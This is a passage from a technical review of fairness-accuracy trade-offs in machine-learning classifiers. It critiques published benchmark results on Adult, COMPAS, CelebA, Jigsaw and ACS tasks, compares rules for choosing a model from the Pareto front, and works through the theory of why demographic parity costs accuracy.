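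The interval covers only one point on the curve at a time. The proof also assumes that the penalty weight is chosen before anyone looks at the data, but a user who wants an accuracy of 0.80 will look for a suitable weight on those same data. Dividing α by the number of weights considered solves both problems for those weights. With 25 weights and 1,234 cases, this increases Hoeffding's margin for accuracy from 0.039 to 0.053. A small sample also gives a wide interval, so a poor model is more likely to pass an audit. Being inside what the paper calls the "permissible" range therefore does not show that a model is good, and the word has no legal meaning here.

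Sometimes only a few held-out cases have a recorded group. Taufiq and colleagues tested this with 50 labelled cases and at least 2,000 unlabelled ones. Filling in the missing groups with a classifier's guesses gave misleading intervals when the classifier was less than 90% accurate. They instead compute the gap from guessed groups on the large sample, use the 50 labelled cases to estimate how far guessing shifts the gap, and add the two intervals. The resulting intervals were wider but contained the curves they should have.

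It is better to compare two models by the difference in their accuracy on the same people. If two models with accuracies near 0.66 disagree on 5% of 1,234 cases, the standard error of that difference is about 0.006. Treating the two accuracies as independent would give 0.019 and hide many real differences.

### A three-way tie on Adult

Ruchte and Grabocka compared COSMOS with ParetoMTL and two hypernetworks, PHN-LS and PHN-EPO, on Adult. The objectives were cross-entropy and the fairness loss. They used 25 evenly spread preferences and five runs, and stopped training early based on validation hypervolume. With the distant reference point (2, 2), COSMOS and both hypernetworks reached a hypervolume of 3.34, and ParetoMTL reached 2.90.

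An appendix table lists a "single task" score of 3.36, which is higher than the score of every method. This is most likely the score of the ideal point rather than of a model from ordinary training, since a cross-entropy of 0.32 and a fairness loss of zero give (2 − 0.32) × 2 = 3.36. The main text omits the score for the fairness datasets because the two single-task optima exclude each other, which is consistent with this explanation. If so, 3.36 is an upper limit for the table, and there may be no model that reaches it.

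The lower end of the scale is just as informative. A constant prediction of 24% for everyone on Adult has a cross-entropy of about 0.55 and no fairness loss, so it scores 1.45 × 2 = 2.90, the same as ParetoMTL. The whole useful range is thus from 2.90 to 3.36. Now suppose a network trained only for accuracy has a cross-entropy of 0.32 and a fairness loss of 0.10. Together with the constant, it scores

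1.68 × 1.90 + 1.45 × 0.10 = 3.34

Two models that require no fairness training could therefore tie with all three methods. The tie between the three methods is weak evidence that they are equally good, and hardly any evidence that they offer useful compromises between accuracy and fairness.

The COMPAS scores are stranger. COSMOS scored 3.72, so if the fairness loss cannot fall below zero, some model on the front must have a cross-entropy of at most 0.14. Cross-entropy is an average over examples, and each wrong prediction has a loss of at least ln 2 ≈ 0.69, so that model is wrong at most 20% of the time. This is far more accurate than the COMPAS models of Taufiq and colleagues and resembles the implausible 2% error that Celik and colleagues later obtained on COMPAS. The COSMOS and Celik results seem to come from the same 20 input columns. (Celik and colleagues' network has 2,811 parameters,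 which matches its layer sizes with 20 inputs.) A column that reveals the label would explain both results.

ParetoMTL scored 2.15 on COMPAS, below the roughly 2.62 that a constant prediction scores. When a competing method does worse than a constant prediction, something probably went wrong in running it, so the margin by which another method beats it is weak evidence that the other method is better.

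### MOSEL, COSMOS and a threshold sweep

Celik and colleagues report relative hypervolume, averaged over five runs, on test error and the equal opportunity gap. The threshold sweep follows Hardt and colleagues and uses an ordinary classifier.

| Dataset | MOSEL, weighted sum | MOSEL, Chebyshev | COSMOS | Threshold sweep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.849 | 0.776 | 0.830 | 0.618 |
| COMPAS | 0.568 | 0.560 | 0.567 | 0.645 |
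| Default | 0.922 | 0.897 | 0.905 | 0.925 |
| FairFace | 0.701 | 0.734 | 0.176 | 0.708 |

On FairFace, both versions of MOSEL beat COSMOS by over 0.5, far more than the run-to-run standard deviations of about 0.04. Celik and colleagues tuned both methods on that dataset, so the result is convincing for this task and network.

MOSEL's advantage over COSMOS on tabular data is small. The weighted-sum version leads by 0.019 on Adult, 0.017 on Default and 0.001 on COMPAS. The standard error of the difference is about 0.007 on Adult and 0.010 on Default, so only the lead on Adult is clearly larger than the noise. Tuning could explain the advantage, because Celik and colleagues chose MOSEL's two learning rates by validation hypervolume and lowered them during training on Adult and Default, but kept the published COSMOS settings, with one fixed learning rate. The Chebyshev version scored below COSMOS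 on all three tabular datasets. Reporting whichever version did better on each dataset would give MOSEL two attempts to COSMOS's one.

The threshold sweep had the highest score on COMPAS, 0.645 against 0.568. It practically tied with MOSEL on Default and fell between the two versions on FairFace. It did much worse only on Adult, probably because of how the sweep was designed. Celik and colleagues vary a target true positive rate that is the same for both groups, so every model in the sweep aims at an equal opportunity gap of zero. This leaves out the ordinary classifier and everything between it and a zero gap. They note that the sweep's models on Adult cluster in a region of low unfairness and high error. Allowing nonzero gaps, as Cruz and Hardt do, would add the missing part of the front with almost no extra computation. The sweep's score of 0.618 on Adult therefore understates how well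 adjusting thresholds can work.

All the models in the sweep target a gap of zero, so the differences between their measured gaps must come mainly from sampling noise and from thresholds that only approximate the target. About twelve of the models are still non-dominated on the FairFace test data.

The ranking also depends on which objectives are used to compute hypervolume. When Celik and colleagues used the smooth losses instead of error and gap, the sweep fell from first place to last on COMPAS, with 0.881 against 0.920 for the weighted-sum version of MOSEL. A lender makes yes-or-no decisions, so the ranking by error and gap is the relevant one, but the probable leak in the COMPAS data makes both rankings on that dataset doubtful.

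### A winner that depends on the measure

Sakata and Fukuchi compared GFB, their method of training features for later thresholding, with four other methods. They evaluated ten trade-off settings per method in each of five runs and used the demographic parity gap as the fairness measure. Each table cell gives hypervolume (higher is better), then inverted hypervolume (lower is better).

| Dataset | GFB | FairBayes | YOTO | EPO | FairBiNN |
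|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 0.820 / 0.227 | 0.726 / 0.262 | 0.607 / 0.322 | 0.773 / 0.456 | 0.692 / 0.383 |
| UTKFace | 0.858 / 0.101 | 0.820 / 0.156 | 0.748 / 0.156 | 0.846 / 0.444 | 0.888 / 0.258 |
| Adult | 0.801 / 0.251 | 0.785 / 0.253 | 0.649 / 0.431 | 0.724 / 0.480 | 0.755 / 0.351 |
| COMPAS | 0.816 / 0.140 | 0.760 / 0.172 | 0.644 / 0.366 | 0.819 / 0.221 | 0.841 / 0.216 |

GFB has the best hypervolume on CelebA and Adult, while FairBiNN has the best on UTKFace and COMPAS. GFB has the best inverted hypervolume on all four datasets.

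Inverted hypervolume here means the area between a reference point at the best corner and the set's models, so one bad model can make it large. Sakata and Fukuchi use it to detect methods that give poor results at some settings. But it also penalises a wide front. For example, with the best corner at (0.10, 0), three models with errors and gaps of (0.15, 0.20), (0.17, 0.08) and (0.24, 0.01) have an inverted hypervolume of 0.0123, while the middle model alone has 0.0056. The two end models more than double the penalty, although no model in the set dominates them.

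Noise also pushes hypervolume and inverted hypervolume in opposite directions. Ten separate training runs, as in EPO and FairBiNN, give noisier results than ten thresholds applied to one network. Lucky runs raise hypervolume and unlucky ones don't lower it, whereas the unlucky ones largely determine inverted hypervolume. This may partly explain why FairBiNN wins on one measure and loses on the other. A developer who will check every model before deployment can discard the bad runs, so hypervolume is more relevant to them. Someone who wants to change the trade-off in a live system without checking again should care more about the worst settings.

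Sakata and Fukuchi also used different rules to choose training checkpoints. They used validation hypervolume, which closely resembles the final score, for GFB and FairBayes, but the validation loss for YOTO and a weighted validation loss for EPO. They explain that computing hypervolume for YOTO at every epoch would have taken much more computation. YOTO came last by hypervolume on every dataset, but it is hard to tell how much of that is due to the method and how much to the selection rule. This problem does not affect the comparison between GFB and FairBayes, which used the same rule.

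Sakata and Fukuchi report how the differences vary between seeds, and these figures weaken some of their conclusions. With five seeds, the three quartiles are the three middle values by the usual formula, so the best and worst seeds do not appear. On CelebA, the quartiles of GFB's lead over EPO are 0.069, 0.070 and 0.081, and the paper concludes that GFB is consistently better. But the mean lead is only 0.047, which is possible only if EPO beat GFB by at least 0.068 on one seed. The same arithmetic shows that FairBayes beat GFB by at least 0.027 on one seed on Adult. On COMPAS, GFB's mean lead over FairBayes is 0.057 but its median lead is 0.002, so two favourable seeds account for nearly all of the mean lead.

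They also moved the reference point over a wide range of distances and found that the hypervolume ranking stayed the same on CelebA and Adult and changed little on the other two datasets. This check takes seconds, and any comparison that relies on hypervolume should include it.

### Choosing one model

Once a set of models has passed these checks, the lender still has to choose one to deploy. Suppose the validation front has six models. The last two columns use error and gap, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1 over the front.

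| Model | Error | Gap | Error in group A | Error in group B | Rescaled sum | Distance to ideal point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.200 | 0.250 | 16.7% | 25.0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| F2 | 0.204 | 0.170 | 17.0% | 25.5% | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| F3 | 0.210 | 0.125 | 18.7% | 24.5% | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| F4 | 0.235 | 0.075 | 22.0% | 25.8% | 0.65 | 0.46 |
| F5 | 0.260 | 0.040 | 25.0% | 27.5% | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| F6 | 0.300 | 0.000 | 30.0% | 30.0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

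Four common rules select four different models:

- **A cap on the gap.** With a limit of 0.05, the most accurate model that qualifies is F5.
- **The bend in the curve.** Draw a straight line between the two ends of the rescaled front and take the model farthest below it. That is the model with the smallest rescaled sum, F3.
- **Distance to the ideal point.** F4 is the closest.
- **No group made worse off.** Compare each group's error with its error under the model the lender uses now, say 18.0% in group A and 28.0% in group B. Only F1 and F2 are at least as good for both groups, and F2 has the smaller gap.

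Choosing a model by the bend or by the distance to the ideal point implies a preference between errors and the gap, even though nobody has to state one. Minimising the rescaled sum gives the full range of errors, 0.10, the same importance as the full range of gaps, 0.25, which means accepting up to four more mistakes per 1,000 applicants for each percentage point off the gap. Going from F2 to F3 adds 1.3 mistakes per point and going from F3 to F4 adds five, so the rule chooses F3. The figure of four comes only from where the front happens to end. A lender willing to accept six mistakes per point would choose F4, and it would do better to state that figure directly.

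Distance to the ideal point also depends on which models happen to be in the set. If the lender removes F6, which nobody was going to deploy, and rescales the remaining models, the closest model changes from F4 to F3. Without any rescaling, the closest is F5.

The rule about groups depends on the model used for comparison. If the lender compares with F1, its most accurate model, no other model on the front can satisfy it. The overall error is a weighted average of the two groups' errors, so a model with a higher overall error must have a higher error in at least one group. The rule is useful only when the comparison is with an older or simpler model that leaves room for improvement, or when harm is measured differently, such as by the share of repayers in each group whom the model rejects. The group errors are still useful when the lender chooses by another rule. For example, moving from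 F3 to F6 closes the gap but raises the error in both groups, from 18.7% to 30.0% in group A and from 24.5% to 30.0% in group B.

A cap is the natural rule when a law or policy sets one, and its main difficulty is noise. F5's measured gap of 0.04 is below the limit of 0.05, but with a standard error of 0.03, there is more than a one-in-three chance that its true gap exceeds the limit. To be 95% confident of meeting the cap, the lender would need a measured gap of about zero with 1,000 borrowers, or 0.034 with 10,000. F5 would fail even with 10,000 borrowers, so the lender would have to look for a model between F5 and F6.

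The lender should choose its selection rule before it sees the test results. Ruchte and Grabocka do this in their CelebA experiment, where they report the model at equal weights without searching the front for a better one. The lender then applies its rule to the validation data and measures the chosen model once on the test data. If the test gap is above the cap, picking another model from the same test results would bring back the selection bias, so the replacement would need new data to confirm it.

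## The measured trade-off on the benchmark datasets

A lender that accepts up to six extra mistakes per 1,000 applicants for each percentage point off the gap will give up at most 0.6 points of accuracy per point of gap removed. Dividing the accuracy lost between two published models by the gap removed gives the corresponding rate for those models. On a plot with the gap on the vertical axis, the front is steepest where this rate is lowest. The rates are approximate when the two models come from different papers.

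A lottery between the ordinary model and a constant classifier puts a ceiling on the price. Halving the ordinary model's share of applicants halves both the gap and the accuracy advantage over the constant, so every point of gap costs the same:

(accuracy of ordinary model − accuracy of constant) / gap of ordinary model

Few lenders would want to decide this way, but a training method that charges more than the lottery isn't worth using.

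### Adult

The first row below comes from Han and colleagues and the next two from Zeng and colleagues. The sensitive attribute is sex.

| Model | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap (points) | Price of the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 85.3% | 16.7 | |
| Network trained on a smoothed gap | 84.0% | 5.4 | 0.12 |
| FairBayes, limit of zero | 83.2% | 0.3 | 0.16 |
| Constant "no" | about 75% | 0 | over 20 |

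Removing nearly the whole gap lowers accuracy by about two points. The lottery would lose 0.6 points of accuracy for each point of gap removed, or about ten points in total. Liu and Vicente's logistic regressions lost 1.5 points over the same range, so the small loss does not depend on one method. On Adult, accuracy does not fall steeply until the gap is almost gone, and giving up the remaining eight points to reach the constant classifier brings no further benefit. If a published front on Adult declines steadily towards 75% accuracy, the decline is probably due to a weakness in the method.

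Taufiq and colleagues describe a gradual curve on Adult, with the demographic parity gap rising slowly as accuracy rises. Their choice of model may partly explain this. For Adult and COMPAS they used logistic regression, where the weight on fairness only scales and shifts the final score, which amounts to moving one cut-off for the whole population. Changing that weight cannot reduce the influence of a feature that is a proxy for sex, and separately trained models achieved better trade-offs than this curve.

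On Adult, the first improvements in equal opportunity also seem to reduce accuracy only slightly. Celik and colleagues' best front dominated 85% of the box between the ideal point and the worst values observed, whereas a straight line would dominate about half.

These trade-offs apply to one income cut-off. Ding and colleagues point out that 50,000 dollars was the 76th percentile of income in the Adult population, but the 88th percentile among Black people and the 89th among women. Always predicting an income below the cut-off is therefore right for almost nine women in ten. They rebuilt the dataset with actual incomes and found that conclusions about fairness methods changed with the cut-off. The two-point loss on Adult therefore applies to predicting who was in the top quarter of earners in 1994, and it may not hold for predicting income in general.

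### COMPAS

The tuned random forest in *FairRF* correctly predicted whether 64.9% of defendants would be rearrested. Its demographic parity gap was 17 points between men and women and 15 points between racial groups. In the usual cleaned file, 2,809 of 6,172 defendants were rearrested, so always predicting "no" is right 54.5% of the time. Replacing a random share of the forest's predictions with "no" would therefore lose about 0.6 points of accuracy for each point removed from the sex gap, and about 0.7 for each point removed from the race gap.

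For sex, the configurations that *FairRF* found had an average gap of 9 points with no loss of accuracy, although the accuracy figures in that comparison are doubtful. For race, the average gap stayed at 15 points. Choosing different forest settings may reduce the gap for sex with little loss of accuracy, but there is no sign that it helps with race. Taufiq and colleagues found that the demographic parity gap for race rises gradually with accuracy, and that near-perfect fairness is much harder to reach on COMPAS than on online comments. Their COMPAS curve has the same single-cut-off limitation as their Adult curve.

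COMPAS is also too small to distinguish between models with similar results. Taufiq and colleagues held out 10% of the data, or about 617 people. If the two groups are of similar size and the model predicts rearrest for about half of each, the standard error is about 4 points for the measured gap between the groups and about 2 points for accuracy. For demographic parity, their confidence intervals showed that every adversarially trained model on Adult had a worse trade-off than was attainable. On COMPAS, they did not show this for any adversarially trained model under any of three criteria. Adversarial training may work better on COMPAS, but intervals this wide would fail to identify many poor models.

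The papers also compare different groups. Taufiq and colleagues compare African American defendants with everyone else, while Sakata and Fukuchi compare white defendants with everyone else. About 900 people in the cleaned file are neither African American nor white, so the first study groups them with white defendants and the second with African American defendants. Celik and colleagues compare defendants by sex, so the curves labelled "COMPAS" in these three papers can show three different gaps.

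The arrest-based labels are a more serious problem. Accuracy on COMPAS measures agreement with arrest records. If the police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, some of the accuracy that a fairer model loses came from reproducing that disparity. The true loss of accuracy could then be smaller than the measured one, and nobody can tell by how much from the dataset alone.

### Default and Bank

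About 22% of the clients in Default missed their payment, and about 12% of those in Bank took out the deposit. Always predicting "no" is therefore right about 78% of the time on Default and 88% on Bank. Even a perfect classifier would lose only about 22 points of accuracy on Default and 12 on Bank by switching to this constant prediction, and a realistic classifier would lose much less.

A front that spans a small range of accuracy can still be steep. If a model were four points more accurate than the constant and had a gap of two points, the lottery would lose two points of accuracy for each point of gap it removed. On Default, with sex as the attribute and equal opportunity as the criterion, the best front of Celik and colleagues dominated 92% of its box, more than on any of their other fairness datasets. The first reductions in the gap there probably lose little accuracy relative to the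 rest of the curve, but this percentage has no units and cannot be converted into accuracy lost per point of gap. The hypernetwork results of Navon and colleagues on Bank cannot be converted either, because their hypervolumes are computed from losses.

### Images and text

For CelebA, Taufiq and colleagues trained a small convolutional network to predict whether a person is smiling, with gender as the sensitive attribute. The demographic parity gap rises sharply once accuracy passes 90%. A developer who starts with the most accurate model can therefore remove a large part of the gap by accepting an accuracy of about 90%. Below that, giving up each further point of accuracy reduces the gap much less.

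Sakata and Fukuchi use the same photographs and attribute but predict whether annotators called the person attractive. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* also has two CelebA tasks, blond hair and smiling, but its models take tables as input, so they presumably use the 40 annotations rather than the photographs. The 90% bend applies only to the first of these set-ups.

On UTKFace, Sakata and Fukuchi predict whether a person is 30 or older, again with gender as the attribute. GFB was often at least as accurate as FairBiNN at gaps that both methods reached, but FairBiNN's separately trained networks reached smaller gaps. A developer who only needs a moderate reduction in the gap could use either method, but the accuracy lost in removing the last few points depends on the method.

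On FairFace, the choice of method can greatly distort the apparent trade-off. MOSEL found many compromises, while the COSMOS front collapsed, although both used the same underlying network. From the COSMOS front alone, a reader might conclude that the task allows almost no compromise.

For online comments, the starting gap depends on how researchers prepare the data. Taufiq and colleagues kept the 107,106 Jigsaw comments that refer to exactly one of the two genders and found that a near-zero gap was easy to reach even at high accuracy. On the sample that Celik and colleagues used, accuracy fell by an average of 0.95 points for each point of gap removed over the whole front. If the classifier at the fair end gave every comment the same label, choosing at random between it and the most accurate classifier would give the same rate.

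Du and colleagues used a balanced sample of Jigsaw and measured the gap by adding up differences over several groups. Moving from their accuracy-heavy weighted sum to the equal-weight one lowered accuracy by 0.4 points and the gap by 1.5 points, or about 0.3 points of accuracy lost per point of gap. The next step, to the equal-ratio CPT model, lost about 1 point of accuracy per point of gap, and the step to the fairness-heavy CPT model lost about 2.6. This front steepens as expected, but its rates can't be compared with those from another study of the same collection of comments, because a constant classifier is 50% accurate on the balanced sample and about 89% accurate in the other study.

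### Tabular foundation models on 132 tasks

The largest set of results comes from *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models*. A tabular foundation model is a network pretrained on many tables. The user supplies labelled records and new cases, and the network predicts the missing labels in one pass without training on the user's data. TabPFNv2.5 and TabICLv2 are recent examples.

The paper introduces FairTFM, a fairness-trained version pretrained on 300,000 synthetic tables. For each table, pretraining treats a random column as the sensitive attribute and uses gradient reversal to discourage the network from encoding that column. A user later marks the real sensitive attribute in the labelled records, but new cases do not need to include it. The fairness weight λ is fixed during pretraining, so each value of λ requires a separate pretrained network.

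The main test has 120 ACS tasks, one for each combination of five prediction problems, three sensitive attributes (sex, race and age) and eight US states. The table gives averages over all 120 tasks, in per cent and percentage points. The equalised odds figure is the larger of the two differences in error rates, whereas other conventions use their sum or average.

| Model | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap | Equalised odds gap | Equal opportunity gap |
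|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabICLv2 | 77.1 | 12.0 | 14.0 | 9.6 |
| TabPFNv2.5 | 77.0 | 12.1 | 14.5 | 9.8 |
| Random forest | 74.5 | 11.3 | 14.7 | 10.0 |
| XGBoost | 74.4 | 11.6 | 14.4 | 9.7 |
| Logistic regression | 72.8 | 10.7 | 13.4 | 9.4 |
| FairTFM, λ = 0.7 | 72.9 | 7.7 | 9.8 | 6.5 |
| FairTFM, λ = 10 | 71.1 | 6.3 | 7.6 | 5.1 |
| FairTFM, λ = 25 | 68.8 | 5.9 | 7.2 | 2.5 |

The two most accurate models were among the least fair, but the figures do not support the paper's conclusion that their accuracy comes with a "substantial" loss of fairness. TabPFNv2.5 is 2.6 points more accurate than XGBoost, and its demographic parity gap is only half a point larger. The random forest is less accurate than both foundation models and has larger gaps on both error-rate measures. On the 12 tasks from other datasets, the random forest has the largest demographic parity gap and logistic regression has the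 largest equalised odds gap. Ordinary models seem to have similar gaps whatever their accuracy.

The paper's main result is that FairTFM improves fairness by 32–75% while lowering accuracy by 2–11%. Both ranges are relative changes and combine comparisons with different baselines. Against TabPFNv2.5, accuracy falls by 5.3% to 10.6%, or 4.1 to 8.2 percentage points. The 2% figure is from the comparison with XGBoost, where accuracy falls by 1.5 points at λ = 0.7. The 75% improvement is for equal opportunity at λ = 25, the setting with the largest drop in accuracy.

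Part of that loss is unrelated to fairness, because FairTFM uses a much lighter network than TabPFNv2.5, with six layers, and its pretraining tables have only 150 rows and six features. On ten tasks, the same light network trained without the fairness components had almost the same accuracy as FairTFM with λ = 0.7 but consistently larger gaps. At that setting, the fairness components may therefore have almost no effect on accuracy, while the smaller network lowers it by several points.

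A user who already has TabPFNv2.5 still has to decide whether to switch, and here the lottery is a demanding comparison. According to Ding and colleagues' national figures, a constant prediction is right 64% of the time on average over the five ACS problems. Mixing TabPFNv2.5 with that constant at random gives these results:

| Demographic parity gap | Accuracy of FairTFM | Accuracy of the lottery |
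|---|---|---|
| 7.7 | 72.9 | 72.3 |
| 6.3 | 71.1 | 70.8 |
| 5.9 | 68.8 | 70.3 |

FairTFM does about as well as the lottery at the first two gaps and worse at the third. The constant's accuracy in the eight states may differ from the national figure by a percentage point or two, so the small differences mean little. But the paper notes that its front is almost a straight line, which is also the shape a lottery produces. Fairness training on a larger network might do much better, as the paper suggests.

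Group-specific thresholds on TabPFNv2.5's probabilities would be a more practical alternative. The paper argues that an off-the-shelf foundation model cannot be given a fairness constraint for a particular task because its weights stay fixed. Thresholds work without changing the weights, though they require the sensitive attribute for each new case. Cruz and Hardt found that a threshold sweep matched or beat 1,000 other models on each of the same five ACS problems, so leaving thresholds out is a serious omission.

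### Demographic parity against equal opportunity

The averages can also be used to compare the two criteria on the same tasks. Comparing FairTFM models with one another removes the effect of network size.

| Step | Accuracy lost | Price, demographic parity | Price, equal opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACS tasks, λ from 0.7 to 10 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| ACS tasks, λ from 10 to 25 | 2.3 | about 6 | 0.9 |
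| Other 12 tasks, λ from 0.7 to 10 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Other 12 tasks, λ from 10 to 25 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |

On the ACS tasks, accuracy falls very steeply once the demographic parity gap is reduced below about 6 points, whereas the equal opportunity gap keeps shrinking at an almost constant loss of accuracy per point. This improvement in equal opportunity is partly misleading, because a developer who reported only that measure would miss a remaining difference in false positive rates. At λ = 25, the equal opportunity gap averages 2.5 points but the equalised odds gap averages 7.2, so the false positive rates must still differ by at least 4.7 points on average.

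XGBoost with a conventional fairness constraint loses the least accuracy in the study for each point of gap it removes. The method reweights the training problem repeatedly and returns a random mixture of models. On the 12 other tasks, ordinary XGBoost has an accuracy of 78.0%, a demographic parity gap of 10.0 points and an equal opportunity gap of 8.5. With a demographic parity constraint, these become 77.7%, 6.2 and 6.0. That is a loss of about 0.08 points of accuracy per point removed from the demographic parity gap, and 0.12 per point removed from the equal opportunity gap. Constraining equal opportunity directly reduced its gap less, to 7.0.

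The paper varied the permitted violation from 0.01 to 0.90 and got nearly the same result throughout. A limit of 0.90 should hardly constrain anything, yet the demographic parity gap was still 6.6 points instead of 10.0. The setting probably never loosened the actual constraint. The sweep therefore gives one point on the XGBoost curve, and varying the constraint properly might give more.

The paper stresses that the constraint cut XGBoost's AUC, a measure of how well scores rank people, from 0.803 to about 0.70, while FairTFM with λ = 0.7 had an AUC of 0.803. This difference matters to a lender that uses the scores to set interest rates. Accuracy is more relevant to a lender that only approves or rejects applicants. The constraint lowered XGBoost's accuracy by 0.3 points, and FairTFM's accuracy was 2.8 points below that of ordinary XGBoost.

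### What the averages hide

An average over 120 tasks combines problems with very different amounts of accuracy to lose. Ding and colleagues' national figures show the range:

| ACS problem | Constant | Gradient-boosted trees | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | 56.7% | 78.5% | 21.8 |
| Income | 63.1% | 79.7% | 16.6 |
| Commuting time | 56.3% | 65.0% | 8.7 |
| Public health insurance | 70.2% | 78.5% | 8.3 |
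| Residential mobility | 73.6% | 75.7% | 2.1 |

FairTFM at λ = 25 loses 8 points on average. A loss that large on residential mobility would put the model well below the constant predictor. So either the loss falls mostly on problems such as employment and income, or the model does worse than the constant predictor on some of the others. Mobility also has almost no gap between men and women to begin with, so including it lowers every model's average gap for sex without testing the model's fairness.

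The gaps vary just as widely. The paper reports an average demographic parity gap of 0.059 for FairTFM at λ = 25, with a standard deviation of 0.14 that it describes as taken over three random seeds. Three non-negative per-seed averages with that mean cannot have a standard deviation above about 0.10, so the reported figure must include variation between tasks. If the gaps are absolute values, as the paper defines them, at least one result must have a gap of more than 35 percentage points. A bank that adopted the model because of its 6-point average could see a gap that large on its own task.

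The figures for the other 12 tasks have a bigger problem. At λ = 25, the average demographic parity gap is 0.011 and the standard deviation is 0.10. Twelve tasks with three seeds give 36 results, and 36 non-negative numbers with that average cannot have a standard deviation above 0.066. Either the table contains an error or gaps in opposite directions cancelled out in the average. The equalised odds and equal opportunity columns are also identical for every FairTFM version, including the standard deviations, which looks like a copying mistake. Until someone resolves these problems, the claim that the model "nearly eliminates" disparities on these datasets deserves little weight, and so do the two trade-off estimates derived above from these figures.

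The eight states cover a range of bias levels, but only Alabama has separate results, and only for the income problem. There, FairTFM competes well with constrained classical models when the attribute is sex, especially on the error-rate criteria. All methods have larger gaps for race. But for age, split at 25, the constrained classical models have clearly better trade-offs for equalised odds and equal opportunity.

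On the Alabama data, a separate classifier was trained to predict the sensitive attribute from the raw features and from each network's internal representation. Averaged over the three sensitive attributes, its AUC was 0.783 from the raw features, 0.746 from the ordinary light network and 0.542 from FairTFM at λ = 25, where 0.5 would mean guessing. The strongest setting therefore removes most of the information about the group, and at least part of the accuracy loss comes from losing features that also helped predict income.

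The closing table lists the cases with enough information to identify a range where narrowing the fairness gap lowers accuracy only slightly, or one where it lowers accuracy sharply. Gaps and accuracy losses are in percentage points, and all figures are approximate.

| Dataset | Criterion | Start: accuracy, gap | Cheap range | Steep range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | Demographic parity | 85%, 17 | 17 to almost 0, at 0.1–0.2 per point | Only the final stretch to the constant (75%) |
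| COMPAS, sex | Demographic parity | 65%, 17 | 17 to 9, apparently free | Not established |
| COMPAS, race | Demographic parity | 65%, 15 | None found by varying forest settings | Not established |
| CelebA, smiling, gender | Demographic parity | Above 90%, gap not comparable | Down to about 90% accuracy | Below 90% accuracy |
| Jigsaw, balanced sample | Equalised odds, summed over groups | 75%, 7 | 7 to 6, at 0.3 | Below 3.5, at 2.6 |
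| 12 mixed tasks, XGBoost | Demographic parity | 78%, 10 | 10 to 6, at 0.1 | Not established |
| 12 mixed tasks, XGBoost | Equal opportunity | 78%, 8.5 | 8.5 to 6, at 0.1 | Not established |
| 120 ACS tasks, TabPFNv2.5 to FairTFM | Demographic parity | 77%, 12 | None: 0.9 from the start | Below 6, at about 6 |
| 120 ACS tasks, TabPFNv2.5 to FairTFM | Equal opportunity | 77%, 10 | None: 1.2 from the start | None: about 1 down to 2.5 |

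## Why fairness costs accuracy on some data and not on other data

Over most of the range on Adult, reducing the demographic parity gap by one point lowers accuracy by between 0.1 and 0.2 points. At the fair end of the range on the ACS tasks, the same reduction lowers accuracy by several points. Part of this difference comes from the data, which is easiest to see with a perfect predictor.

Suppose two groups of equal size have base rates of 30% and 10%. A perfect predictor approves exactly those shares, so its demographic parity gap is 20 points. To close the gap, it must approve the same share r of both groups. If a group's approvals and its actual positives differ in number, at least that many decisions are wrong, so the overall error is

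error ≥ ½|0.30 − r| + ½|r − 0.10| ≥ ½(0.30 − 0.10) = 0.10

Any r between 10% and 30% reaches this minimum. At r = 20%, the predictor rejects a third of the positives in one group and approves a ninth of the negatives in the other. Equal opportunity doesn't require these errors, because a perfect predictor already satisfies it.

When the groups differ in size, the smallest possible error is

smaller group's share × (difference in base rates − permitted gap)

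On Adult, about 30% of men and 11% of women have the positive label, and women make up a third of the records. A classifier that predicts the positive label at the same rate for both groups (demographic parity) must therefore have an error of at least about 6%. This limit applies to total error, and the accuracy a real model loses by moving to parity can be much smaller. An ordinary network already misclassifies about 15% of people on Adult, and it can get close to parity with about two points more error. Many of its predictions are borderline, with a probability near 50%, and changing them adds few mistakes. A perfect predictor has no borderline cases, so every decision changed to reach parity adds a mistake, and its error rises by the full 6 points or so. Better features can therefore increase the accuracy lost to demographic parity, even if they also make the fair model more accurate.

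Tasks like predicting residential mobility are at the other extreme. Their features are so weak that an ordinary model makes nearly the same prediction for everyone, so there is almost no gap between groups to remove.

### The general result

Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, derive the cost for any data distribution. Let η(x) be the probability that a person with features x has the positive label. Let s(x) be the probability that this person belongs to the group with the higher approval rate, and p that group's share of the population. For demographic parity, the best classifier approves when

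η(x) − ½ > λ(s(x) − p)

where a tighter limit on the gap needs a larger λ. If the group is one of the features, s(x) is always 0 or 1 and the rule becomes the pair of group thresholds. Compared with the most accurate classifier, the rule raises the error by

E[ |2η(X) − 1| × 1(the decision on X changes) ]

Parity reduces accuracy only a little if the features that predict the label reveal little about the group. In one of Menon and Williamson's illustrations, x is spread evenly between −1 and 1, the label is positive when x is above 0, and the favoured group is everyone with x above t. At t = 0, the label and the group coincide, and parity reduces accuracy by 50 points. At t = 0.5, it reduces accuracy by about 17 points. Both fronts are straight lines because x determines the label exactly, leaving no borderline cases. The front curves when a higher x makes a positive label more likely but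 not certain.

Menon and Williamson also prove that the front is convex, so each further one-point reduction in the gap lowers accuracy by at least as much as the one before. The proof covers differences between rates but not the ratio of approval rates, which some regulators use. It applies to the best possible classifiers for the whole population, including those that make some decisions at random.

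### When one group is harder to predict

Equal opportunity did not reduce accuracy in the first example only because the predictor was perfect. *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?* (Dutta, Wei and colleagues, 2019) shows how fairness can reduce accuracy when the features predict the label less well in one group. In its example, half of each group is qualified, and everyone takes an exam. Qualified people average 4 in both groups, while unqualified people average 0 in the advantaged group and 1 in the disadvantaged group. Scores have a standard deviation of 1 around each average. The exam therefore separates qualified from unqualified people less clearly in the disadvantaged group.

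| Group and threshold | Qualified people rejected | Unqualified people approved | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advantaged, most accurate (2.0) | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Disadvantaged, most accurate (2.5) | 6.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Disadvantaged, equal opportunity (2.0) | 2.3% | 15.9% | 9.1% |

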